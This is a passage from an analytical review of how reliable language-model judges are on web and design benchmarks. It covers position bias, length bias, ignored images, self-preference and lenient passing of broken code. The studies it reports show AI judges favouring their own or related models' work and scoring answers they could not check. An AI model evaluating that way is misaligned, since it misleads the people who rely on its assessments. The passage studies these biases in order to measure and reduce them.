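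Settling equal scores with a coin toss, which would be right about half the time, reduces the advantage of four scores from 21 points to 11. The extra ties explain roughly half of the reported gain. The other half is real, because the four-score judge broke ties correctly more often than a coin would, and chance would not easily produce an 11-point gap on 200 pairs. Excluding ties gives a gap of eight points, but compares the judges on different sets of pairs.

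It is less clear why the four scores helped. The average of four whole numbers from 1 to 10 can take 37 values instead of ten, so even giving the same overall score four times and averaging the results would produce fewer ties. The four-score judge also assessed the screenshot and the code separately, which might have kept its assessment of one from influencing the other. Asking the single-score judge four times and averaging its answers would show how much of the improvement comes from finer scores alone.

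### Rankings and single pages

*ArtifactsBench* reports 94.4% consistency with WebDev Arena. This sounds like agreement on 94.4% of pages, but it compares two rankings of models. The measure, a normalised version of Spearman's footrule, adds up how many places each model moves between the two lists:

consistency = 1 − (total places moved / largest possible total)

With 12 models, for example, the largest possible total is 72. If two pairs of neighbours swap places, four models each move by one rank, and consistency is 1 − 4/72, or 94.4%. A random order would score about 34% on average, rather than zero.

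The judge scored answers to the 1,825 tasks in *ArtifactsBench*, while the voters compared answers to their own requests, so they assessed different pages. The result shows that models with high scores from the judge also tend to do well in the votes. Newer and larger models are usually better at most things, so even a crude measure of general ability could produce a similar ranking. The evidence in *ArtifactsBench* about individual pages comes from the separate study with engineers.

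Liu and colleagues similarly compared their ranking of 17 models with Code Arena's and found a Spearman correlation of 0.890. They describe the two lists as broadly matching in four tiers: ranks 1 to 5, 6 to 10, 11 to 14 and 15 to 17. If both lists had the same models in each tier but ordered them randomly within it, the correlation would still average 0.93. The reported correlation is therefore good evidence that the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, but not that it can order the top five.

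In *WebCraftBench*, the correlation between appearance and usability was 0.85 across models but only 0.36 across individual applications. The average attractiveness of a model's pages therefore predicts their average usability much better than the look of a single page predicts whether that page works.

A judge can be wrong about many pages and still rank the models in the correct order, as an invented example shows. Models X, Y and Z are compared in pairs, 100 times per pair.

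| Pairing | Voters' choices | Judge's choices | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X 60, Y 40 | X 60, Y 40 | 60 |
| Y against Z | Y 60, Z 40 | Y 60, Z 40 | 60 |
| X against Z | X 70, Z 30 | X 70, Z 30 | 70 |

The judge disagrees with the voters on 110 of 300 pairs, so its agreement rate is only 63%. It still ranks X, Y and Z exactly as the voters do, because its mistakes cancel out. Between X and Y, for example, it wrongly gives each of them 20 wins. Both the judge and the voters give X 130 wins, Y 100 and Z 70.

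If the judge makes the same number of mistakes between X and Y, but 30 favour Y and only ten favour X, it still matches 60 of those 100 votes and 63% of votes overall. But Y now beats X by 60 to 40 and moves into first place, with 120 wins to X's 110. The judge with the wrong ranking therefore has the same agreement rate as the judge with the correct one.

The effect of a judge's mistakes on a ranking also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue from simulations and two collections of human-rated texts that agreement rates mostly reflect mistakes between closely ranked items, which do little damage to the overall ranking. Mistakes between items far apart damage it more but barely affect the agreement rate. Brocai and Becker recommend reporting accuracy separately for close and distant pairs. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*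 cites an earlier comparison of 48 judges, which also found that a judge's accuracy on individual verdicts can differ from its accuracy in ranking.

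## Experiments on order and length

Comparisons with experts and voters show how often a judge is wrong, but seldom why. An experiment can isolate one cause by changing something that should make no difference, such as which page comes first, and checking whether the verdict changes. This requires no human labels, because if a judge prefers Page A in one order and Page B in the other, at least one verdict must be wrong.

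### How a swap test works

In a swap test, the judge compares the same two pages twice, once in each order. Its consistency is the share of pairs on which it gives the same verdict both times. If a page wins in only one position, the judge has favoured that position.

A judge can be inconsistent without leaning towards either slot on average. Suppose judges P and Q each change their verdicts on 20 of 100 pairs when the order is swapped. P favours the first slot all 20 times, while Q favours each slot ten times. Both are 80% consistent, but P leans towards the first slot by 20 percentage points and Q doesn't lean at all.

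Some changes may come from randomness rather than order, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Running the judge twice in the same order would show how many changes to expect from randomness alone.

### Swapped webpages

Li and colleagues ran the test on WebDevJudge with three judges, which either gave a direct verdict or scored both pages on the rating scale. All figures are percentages of pairs. The last column is the larger group of changed verdicts minus the smaller.

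| Judge and prompt | Same verdict | Change favoured first page | Change favoured second page | Average lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, direct | 89.6 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 to first |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, rating scale | 87.9 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 4.7 to second |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 83.3 | 0.9 | 15.8 | 14.9 to second |
| GPT-4.1, rating scale | 85.2 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 8.8 to second |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 84.1 | 11.6 | 4.3 | 7.3 to first |
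| DeepSeek-V3, rating scale | 83.5 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 1.9 to second |

DeepSeek-V3 changed about one verdict in six with either prompt, but its lean went from 7.3 points towards the first page with one prompt to 1.9 points towards the second page with the other. A lean measured with one prompt therefore can't be used to correct results from another. Randomness probably doesn't explain most of the changed verdicts from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, because Li and colleagues ran both at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's answers most repeatable.

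The rating-scale prompt included an instruction to avoid position bias, while the published prompt for direct verdicts does not. The judges were similarly consistent with both. The prompts differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, but the instruction did not eliminate position bias.

The agreement rate would not have revealed any of this, because swapping the pages changed each judge's agreement with the experts by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. The experts preferred the first page in 269 pairs and the second in 276, so a judge that favoured the second page gained about as many correct verdicts as it lost.

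Li and colleagues checked the expert labels of the pairs whose verdicts changed and found that ties were no more common than wins for either page. They conclude that position bias is not just a product of ambiguous cases, where the two pages are equally good. The finding supports this less strongly than it seems to, because ties make up only a sixth of the whole set. If 30% of the changed pairs were ties and each page had won 35%, the finding would still hold, but the verdict on a tied pair would be about twice as likely to change as the verdict on a pair with a winner.

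### Stronger effects in graphic design

Order had a far larger effect on the judges that Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested on *TASTE*, a collection of posters, logos and other designs made by image generators. Professional designers compared the designs on nine criteria, with five designers for each criterion. Six open multimodal models then judged the same 4,320 pairs in both orders.

| Judge | Chose the same slot in both orders | Agreement with designers on the other pairs | Agreement on all pairs |
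|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 86.8% | 65.6% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.9% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.1% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.9% | 54.6% | 52.8% |

In the last column, each pair on which the judge chose the same slot twice counts as half a point, the average score for a coin toss. For Qwen3-VL-4B, this gives 0.775 × 0.5 + 0.225 × 0.63, or about 53%. None of the judges did much better than chance.

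Zhu and colleagues interpret the table as a trade-off: the judges with the most position bias also distinguish better between designs when they do reach a verdict. Selection could produce the same pattern, because if order sways a judge in all but the most obvious cases, the verdicts that survive the swap will mostly concern easy pairs. Comparing the judges on the same pairs would help show which explanation is right.

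These rates are much higher than those on webpages, partly because the judges are fairly small models and had no code to read. They also had to answer A or B, so a judge that couldn't see a difference couldn't call a tie and might choose the same slot every time.

In the figures reported by Zhu and colleagues, abstract criteria such as colour harmony and visual hierarchy produced the most position bias in four of the six judges, although the paper claims this for all six. For the other two, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-27B, the worst criterion was colour accuracy, which only asks whether a design has the colours the brief requested. In the aesthetics part of the study, order affected all six judges least when they were asked which design was better overall. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, chose the same slot in both orders for 28% of those pairs, compared with 46% for colour harmony. Each criterion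 had its own set of briefs, so the designs may account for some of the difference. Even so, anyone who asks a judge for separate verdicts on layout, colour and typography should run the swap test on each of them.

### Inconsistency without a lean

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of text answers in seven languages. On average, the judges kept 64.8% of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. They chose whichever answer was shown first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever was shown second 4.2% of the time.

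Qwen3-32B behaved much like the invented judge Q. It had almost no average lean, yet it changed 31.9% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Only about a third of those changes were full reversals, in which the same slot won twice, and the rest were between a win and a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 had no lean either but kept 87.4% of its verdicts, so reporting only the lean would make the two judges look equally reliable. Mikhailov and colleagues ran each judge only once per order, so some of the changes could be random.

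### Judging both orders

To counter order bias on WebDevJudge, Li and colleagues had the judge compare pages in both orders and called a tie whenever the verdicts differed. This doubled the number of calls to the judge and mostly lowered agreement with the experts.

| Judge and prompt | One order | Both orders, changes called ties | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, direct | 70.0% | 68.6% | −1.4 |
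| Claude 4 Sonnet, rating scale | 70.2% | 68.3% | −1.9 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 68.7% | 68.8% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4.1, rating scale | 70.3% | 68.3% | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 66.7% | 64.2% | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, rating scale | 67.1% | 64.4% | −2.7 |

The rule turns a verdict into a tie only if the verdict changes with the order of the pages, so the whole loss comes from those verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 changed 16.5% of its verdicts on the rating scale, and its overall agreement with the experts fell by 2.7 points. On the changed pairs, a tie therefore matched the experts about 16 points less often than the original verdict had, because the experts picked a winner in five out of six pairs. A tie is always wrong when the experts picked a winner, whereas a verdict that depends on the order is sometimes right.

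The figure is lower because the rule no longer counts some correct verdicts that the judge had reached by luck, not because the judge got worse. Giving half a point for a changed verdict, as Zhu and colleagues do, avoids the penalty when every pair has a winner.

Showing each pair once, in random order, requires no extra comparisons and protects a ranking from the judge's lean toward the second page. Suppose two models are equally good and GPT-4.1 compares their pages with the direct prompt. If every verdict that changed with the order were a full reversal and there were no ties, the model whose pages always came second would win about 57% of the time. It would win half of the consistent verdicts, which make up 83.3% of the total, plus the 15.8% that favour the second slot. That is a bigger advantage than the 54% win rate implied by the gap between the top two models on the January leaderboard.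 With random order, each model would win about half the time. Order would still decide one verdict in six, however, and nobody could tell from a single verdict whether order had decided it.

### Using people to settle changed verdicts

The swap test shows where human labels would help most. GPT-4.1's direct verdicts in one order matched the experts on 68.7% of pairs, and it changed its verdict on 16.7% of pairs when the order was swapped. If people judged only the changed pairs, and matched the expert labels on them as often as they did across the whole benchmark (84.6%), overall agreement would rise to between 77% and 83%, depending on how many of those pairs were ties. If people judged the same number of randomly chosen pairs, agreement would rise only to about 71%.

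This estimate may be optimistic, because pairs that confuse a judge could be harder for people too, and one person's opinion may not settle them. In *TASTE*, the five designers split three to two on 47% of pairs, so a randomly chosen designer sides with the majority on those pairs only 60% of the time.

People may also favour an answer because of its position. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of the cases where they chose a winner, on every criterion except safety. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so we can't tell from the data whether the A answers were better or the annotators were biased towards that position. Randomizing the order for people as well as for the judge would prevent such a bias from favouring one model.

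People also need to check some of the consistent verdicts. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly one in five of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. A swap test can't detect these mistakes, including any caused by length.

### Longer answers

Longer answers can be better, and people often prefer them, so a judge that often picks the longer of two answers isn't necessarily biased. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore compared 12 judges with people on the same pairs. After an adjustment for ties, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people chose it in 60.2%. Ten of the judges chose it more often than people did, by margins from 1.8 percentage points for LLaMA-3.1-8B to 11.3 for GPT-4o-mini.

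On overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. But when one answer was at least twice as long, the judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did.

Part of the excess probably arises because judges tend not to call ties. When people called a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, so length seems to act as a tie-breaker when the judge has no better basis for choosing.

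A fixed penalty for length would not correct the judges' length bias in every case. In English, the judges chose the longer answer 61.4% of the time and people 53.9%, so a penalty could bring them closer. In Hindi, people chose it 77.0% of the time and the judges 74.2%, so the same penalty would make the judges less accurate. Researchers need human labels to find out whether judges choose longer answers more or less often than people do for a particular kind of material.

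These comparisons can't show that length itself caused the difference, because longer answers also have different content. To separate the two, *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) took 200 answers, mostly to questions about images, and padded copies of them with redundant sentences. The judge compared each original with its padded version twice, once in each order, so that position bias would not be mistaken for length bias.

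The five multimodal judges in this test were less robust to padding than to a change of order, and some strongly favored the padded answers. The padding score is how often a judge chose the concise version when it had to pick one of the two. A judge with no preference about padding would therefore score about 50%, which could easily be mistaken for a serious bias.

None of these length results come from webpages, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether their judges ignored length as instructed. A direct test would be to add unused functions to a page, without changing what a visitor sees, and check whether the scores for functionality or appearance rise. The score for code quality should fall, since unused code makes a program harder to maintain.

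### Images that judges ignore

Lee and colleagues also tested whether judges look at the image at all. They wrote questions that nobody could answer without the image, had judges score the answers from 1 to 10, and then repeated the scoring with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture in its place. The measure is the share of the possible drop that occurred:

sensitivity to the image = (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

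An answer that falls from 9 to 7 has lost two of a possible eight points, or 25%. An increase counts as zero.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| Average of all judges tested | 28.7% | 51.6% |

Many judges therefore gave high scores to answers they could not check. In one case, the question was about figures in a financial report, and the replacement picture showed elephants. The judge identified the picture as unrelated but treated this as unimportant, and assessed only whether the answer was internally consistent.

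Letting judges decline to give a score helped little when the image was black. GPT-5 mini declined in only 9% of such cases. A prompt that made it inspect the question, image and answer separately raised its sensitivity to a black image from 11% to 37%. The same prompt also made its scores slightly less stable under harmless changes, such as rotating the image.

The results suggest another explanation for why removing the screenshot made so little difference on WebDevJudge: the judges may have made little use of it even when they had it. A benchmark builder could test this by replacing the screenshot with a black one and leaving the code unchanged. A judge told to trust the screenshot over the code should then treat the page as one that failed to load and score its appearance much lower.

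## Experiments on judges scoring their own model's work

Self-preference is harder to measure than position bias, because an experimenter can't change which model wrote a page. When a judge gives its own model's book review page the highest score, the page may simply be the best one.

### Separating quality from self-preference

Suppose models M and N each write pages for the same requests, and then both models and a group of people score all the pages. These invented figures are average scores out of 100.

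| Scored by | M's pages | N's pages | M's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| M as judge | 82 | 66 | 16 |
| N as judge | 72 | 68 | 4 |

M scores its own pages 12 points above the human score and N's pages 6 points above it. Six of those points are general leniency, and the other six are self-preference. N adds 8 points to its own pages and 2 to M's, so its bonus for itself is also 6 points, even though it ranks its rival first. The calculation is:

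self-preference = the judge's lead for its own model − the human lead for that model

For M this gives 16 − 10 = 6. For N it gives −4 − (−10) = 6.

Without the human scores, we would know only that the two judges put M's lead at 16 points and 4 points. Their bonuses must add up to 12, but M's could be zero and N's 12, or the reverse. Adding more judges helps only if they don't all misjudge the same model in the same direction. This matters for the four studies below because they all rely mainly on other models, not people, to establish how good the work is.

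### Using other models to establish quality

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human scores with "gold judgments", the combined verdicts of three models that were not being tested. Each judge compared its own text answers with another model's, presented in both orders. The paper measured a judge's bias as the share of wins it gave itself minus the share the gold judgments gave it.

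If anything, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated itself against Llama-3.1-70B. It awarded itself 52.3% of wins, while the gold judgments gave it 54.5%. Llama awarded Qwen 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' judgments would suggest self-preference. With 500 questions, however, chance could easily produce a difference of two points, and the gold judgments matched human choices on only 74 of 100 test cases.

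The study found much larger biases in small models. The bias was 41.7 points for the smallest version of Qwen2.5, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion. Part of the small models' measured bias may come from poor judgment rather than self-preference. For example, if a tiny model deserved to win 8% of its comparisons with a much stronger one but picked winners at random, it would choose itself 50% of the time. This method would then record a bias of 42 points, even though the model had no preference for its own work.

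Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality from the comparison. Twenty models answered 100 text questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each judge then compared its own answers with equal answers from other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

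LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of these pairs. When it compared two equal answers by other models, it chose a given one both times in 43.4% of pairs. The 30.7-point difference measures its self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer less often than its baseline, in 19.3% of pairs compared with 42.2%.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the 20 judges could recognise a clearly better answer, and seven were right less than 80% of the time. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured their own work by more than eight points, four disfavoured it by more than eight, and three fell in between.

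The baseline corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but not for their preferences in style. If a judge favors bullet points in any answer, and its own model uses many of them, the method counts that as self-preference. The pairs treated as equal may also not be equal. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, about twice the gap that Yang and colleagues treated as negligible. If both overrated Claude's answers, the rival answers in those pairs were better, and a fair judge would appear biased against Claude. Only a large error could explain all of Claude's 23-point gap, but smaller negative results are less certain.

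### Comparing many judges on the same work

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that multimodal models gave their own image captions with the scores other models gave those captions. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, for a total of 1.296 million scores.

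The analysis first puts every judge's scores on a common scale, so that generous judges don't stand out. Then, for each caption writer, it measures how many standard deviations each judge's score lies from the average of all 12 judges. All 12 models rated their own captions above that average, with or without the reference captions. Without self-preference, only about half would be expected to do so.

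With references, the figures ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges. GPT-4o's figure was 0.55. These figures measure how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds. If the other 11 judges agree almost exactly, even a small bonus will produce a figure near 3.

One caption by Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. Most judges gave it less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it full marks. A model that misreads a picture when writing may misread it the same way when judging. Similarly, a model that misses an error when writing a webpage, such as star ratings that don't respond to clicks, may well miss it again when it reads the code as a judge.

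Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had models rank answers instead of scoring them. Eight models from four companies answered 620 medical questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked the eight answers to each question from best to worst without seeing which model wrote each one. The table compares the average rank that the other seven models gave a model's answers with the average rank it gave them itself. The first two columns are calculated from the published win rates and biases.

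| Model | Place given by the others | Place given by itself | Places gained | Extra points on a 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
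| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 raised its own answers by less than the two GPT models raised theirs, but this may not mean it is less biased. The other models already placed its answers second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by nearly that much.

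The last column shows why raw scores can mislead about whether a judge favors its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 94% of the competing answers, so it must have scored those answers even more harshly.

As in the two-judge example, there are no human scores for comparison, so these rankings can't show whether a model overrates itself or the others underrate it. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared. The effect also varies with the material. When the same eight models ranked simulated consultations with patients, the average gain was only 0.53 to 0.62 places. Neither result is therefore a good estimate for webpages.

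### Favouritism within families

Judges may also favour work by related models. Koyama and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 gave unusually high scores to captions by two of its successors, which reused parts of its training data or components. Four models built on Qwen gave one another 12 scores, nine of which were above average. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, although they come from different companies.

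In the medical study, judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues warn that this average can't isolate favouritism towards a relative, because it includes each judge's opinion of its own answer. Combining it with the average of 1.22 for a model's own answers gives an estimate. Let *x* be the number of places a judge adds to its own answer and *y* the number it adds to its relative's, both compared with judges from other families. The family average means that:

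(*x* + *y*) / 2 = 1.27

The figure of 1.22 compares a model with seven other judges, one of which is its relative, so:

*x* − *y*/7 = 1.22

The estimated bias is about 1.4 places for a judge's own answers and 1.2 for those of another model from the same company. On this material, replacing a judge with another model from the same company would therefore have removed little of the bias.

### Style and model names

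Judges can be biased when scoring their own model's work even if they don't know who wrote it. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names for 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore does very little to reduce the bias.

Style seems to matter more. Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both sides' answers in the same style, and the measured bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. A benchmark builder can't restyle webpages this way, because their style is part of what the judge is scoring. But a program could strip the comments from the code and rename its variables without changing what visitors see. If the judge's scores then fell more for its own model's pages than for other pages, the bias would come partly from how that model writes code.

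Changes to the prompt have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues asked four strongly biased judges to pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9%, which means the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. In the medical study, removing the five scoring criteria barely changed the bias (1.26 places without them). Ansari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which self-preference persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

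### Two webpage leaderboards

None of these four studies used webpages. Two webpage benchmarks show how the problem can arise there, although neither measured self-preference.

In the video test by Dai and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 was the judge and also wrote the pages with the highest average score, 79.14, against 78.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap of 0.65 points is less than one extra pass per 100 checks, so a very small bias toward its own pages could have decided first place. Chance could also have decided it, since the judge's scores varied by 0.48 points (one standard deviation) across repeated runs on a subset of pages.

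Kimi also helped to build the test. It wrote the descriptions of real websites that other models later adapted, and it was one of five models that produced candidate reference pages and checklists. Each of the five could supply up to 50 of the 175 reference pages. Kimi may be better at reproducing pages it designed, which would give it an advantage even if people did all the judging. GPT-5.2 may have the same advantage, since it was also one of the five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not, although an earlier Claude model was.

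These results don't prove that Kimi favoured itself, because it may have written the best pages, and a fair judge would then have ranked it first too.

*ArtifactsBench* is a better test because it used two judges. The judge for its main results was an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked highest, with 57.01 and 56.79 points. Claude Sonnet 4 followed with 55.76. Of these two Gemini versions, the second judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored only the one that had served as the first judge. It gave that version 71.01 points and Claude Sonnet 4 78.86. The table shows where five models ranked among the 24 that both judges scored.

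| Model | Place with Gemini as judge | Place with Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (early version) | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21 | 22 |

Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, and all three of its models did better with Gemini as the judge than with Qwen. A preference for models from the same company would produce this pattern, but three models are too few to establish one. Qwen's judging could also explain the pattern, since it agreed with the engineers' rankings on only 71% of pairs, compared with 91% for Gemini. Where the two judges differ, Gemini's order is usually more likely to be right, though perhaps not for its own pages. Qwen showed no sign of favouring itself, as it ranked its own pages one place lower than Gemini did.

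In a later set of results, the release version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked GPT-5 first with 72.55 points, Claude Opus 4.1 second with 59.76 and itself third with 57.74. These scores rule out a bonus for its own pages large enough to overcome a 15-point lead, but not a smaller bonus. Judge N in the invented table also ranked a rival first despite a self-preference of six points.

### A judge from another family

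The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a model family with no pages in the comparison. This removes self-preference, but the new judge may still favour certain models, as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 did, and may be less accurate. On *ArtifactsBench*, replacing Gemini with Qwen would have removed any bonus for Google's models but roughly tripled the judge's disagreements with the engineers. An outside judge is therefore most useful when it is about as accurate as the judge it replaces, or as a check on the top-ranked models.

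### Panels of judges

Using a panel reduces the effect of each judge's bias toward its own pages. If M and N in the invented table judge together, their average scores are 77 for M's pages and 67 for N's, which restores the true ten-point lead because their bonuses happen to be equal. But a third model that isn't on the panel gets no bonus, so it would score three points too low relative to both.

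Models' votes for themselves can affect a ranking even when the panel is large. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked fourth on the average of all eight judges, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. Without each model's own vote, the averages work out to 4.7 for Sol and 4.5 for Sonnet, which reverses their order. Leaving out votes from the model's whole family would be safer still, given how much judges seem to favour related models. If judges gave scores instead of ranks, builders would also have to adjust for how strict each judge is, because different models would be scored by different sets of judges.

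Koyama and colleagues built Pomms, a panel that combines the scores of several captioning judges using weights learned from human ratings. A five-judge version reduced the bonus for InternVL's captions from 3.03 to 0.34 and the bonus for GPT-4o's from 1.08 to 0.23. It matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone on one test (a rank correlation of 0.564 against 0.561) and slightly less well on another (0.590 against 0.615).

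Part of the reduction in bias comes from how the study measures it. The study defines bias as distance from the average judge, and a panel of five of those judges will naturally be close to that average. If all the judges overrated the same model, the panel would too, and this measure wouldn't detect it.

### Human scores for each generator

Human scores can reveal shared preferences, but only if there are enough scores for each generator (each model that wrote pages). A check that pools all the generators can easily miss self-preference. With ten generators, only nine of the 45 possible pairings, or 20%, include the judge's own model. If self-preference made the judge wrong on an extra 15% of those pairs, its overall agreement with people would fall by only three points, say from 90% to 87%, and most readers would still consider it reliable.

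The human check of the video test covered 50 pairs. If Dai and colleagues drew them evenly from all 19 models, only about five included a page by Kimi. The judge disagreed with the designers on two of the 50 pairs, and its 96% agreement rate would be the same whether or not those mistakes favoured Kimi.

A correction based on pooled errors also fails to remove a judge's bias toward its own model. Suppose a judge adds six points to its own model's pages and scores the other nine models correctly. If the sample has equal numbers of pages from each model, the judge's average error is 0.6 points. Subtracting 0.6 from every score doesn't change the ranking, and the judge's own model is still six points too high relative to the rest.

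Estimating the judge's error separately for each generator takes many labels. If the error on a single page typically varies by 15 points, 20 human-scored pages per generator would measure the average error to within about 6.6 points. That is too rough to detect a six-point bonus reliably. About 215 pages per generator would narrow the margin to two points. Builders with a limited budget could concentrate their labels on the judge's own model and its closest rivals, where a bonus is most likely to change the ranking.

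For the video test, even human scores for all 175 of Kimi's pages would have a margin of error of about two points at that level of variation. Those scores could show a large bonus but couldn't confirm a lead of 0.65 points, so it would be more accurate to report Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as tied.

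## Experiments on lenient and compressed scores

Unlike self-preference, which affects one model's pages, some errors distort a judge's scores for every model's pages. Researchers often call all of these errors leniency, although they need different remedies. In this invented example, people and three judges score three online shops out of 10.

| Shop | People | Judge F | Judge G | Judge H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
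| Attractive, but the checkout is broken | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Plain, and everything works | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Attractive, and everything works | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| **Average** | **5** | **7** | **5** | **6.7** |

Judge F is lenient and adds two points to every shop's score. Judge G compresses its scores. Their average and order are right, but the best and worst shops are two points apart instead of six. Judge H misses the broken checkout, so it ranks a shop that can't take orders above one that can.

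### Broken functions passed as working

Li and colleagues measured Judge H's kind of error with WebDevJudge-Unit, the set of 502 small tasks described earlier, in which 279 functions worked and 223 did not. They took 105 requests from WebDevJudge and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write up to five tasks per request, each with an expected result.

The published results give each judge's precision (the share of its passes that were correct) and recall (the share of working functions that it passed). GPT-4.1, which read only the code, had a precision of 72.1% and a recall of 90.0%. Those two figures are enough to work out how many broken functions it passed:

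working functions passed = 0.900 × 279 = 251

all functions passed = 251 / 0.721 = 348

broken functions passed = 348 − 251 = 97

share of broken functions passed = 97 / 223 = 43%

UI-TARS-1.5, the agent that operated the page, had a precision of 82.4% and a recall of 70.3%, so it passed 196 of the 279 working functions (0.703 × 279) and 238 functions in all (196 / 0.824). The other 42 functions it passed were broken, which is 19% of the 223 broken functions. It failed the remaining 83 working functions, or 30%.

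| Judge | Working functions passed | Broken functions passed | Correct verdicts | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading code | 90% | 43% | 377 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading code | 94% | 51% | 370 | 75% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 70% | 19% | 377 | 47% |

GPT-4.1 and the agent were equally accurate, but they erred in opposite directions. The true pass rate was 56%. A benchmark that relied on GPT-4.1's verdicts would overstate it by about 14 percentage points, and one that relied on the agent's would understate it by about eight. This difference shows up in a judge's sensitivity (the share of working functions it passes) and specificity (the share of broken functions it rejects), but not in its overall accuracy.

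Some of the code readers' leniency comes from never running the page. In 36% of the broken cases, a control was present but did nothing. In another 15%, an earlier step failed, such as importing a quiz before answering it, and 9% were loading problems. The code in such cases can look complete. A further 31% involved missing elements, which a careful reader of the code is more likely to notice.

A few of the failures came from faults in the tasks, such as one that expected scrolling through a chat to log the user out. The published percentages imply that about 19 of the 223 failures involved an unreasonable, ambiguous or overly detailed requirement. Even if GPT-4.1 passed all 19, excluding them would lower its false-pass rate only from 43% to 38%.

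A stricter rule would be to pass a function only if both the code reader and the agent pass it. GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS together would then pass at most 19% of the broken functions but reject 30% to 40% of the working ones.

### Newer judges that check the result

Newer agents seem to reject fewer working functions. *TeleGen* (2026), a paper on generating web applications, used the agent WebVoyager as a judge. WebVoyager passed 493 tasks and failed 154. A person who could not see the verdicts reviewed 30 of the passes and 30 of the failures, and agreed with 28 of the passes and 26 of the failures.

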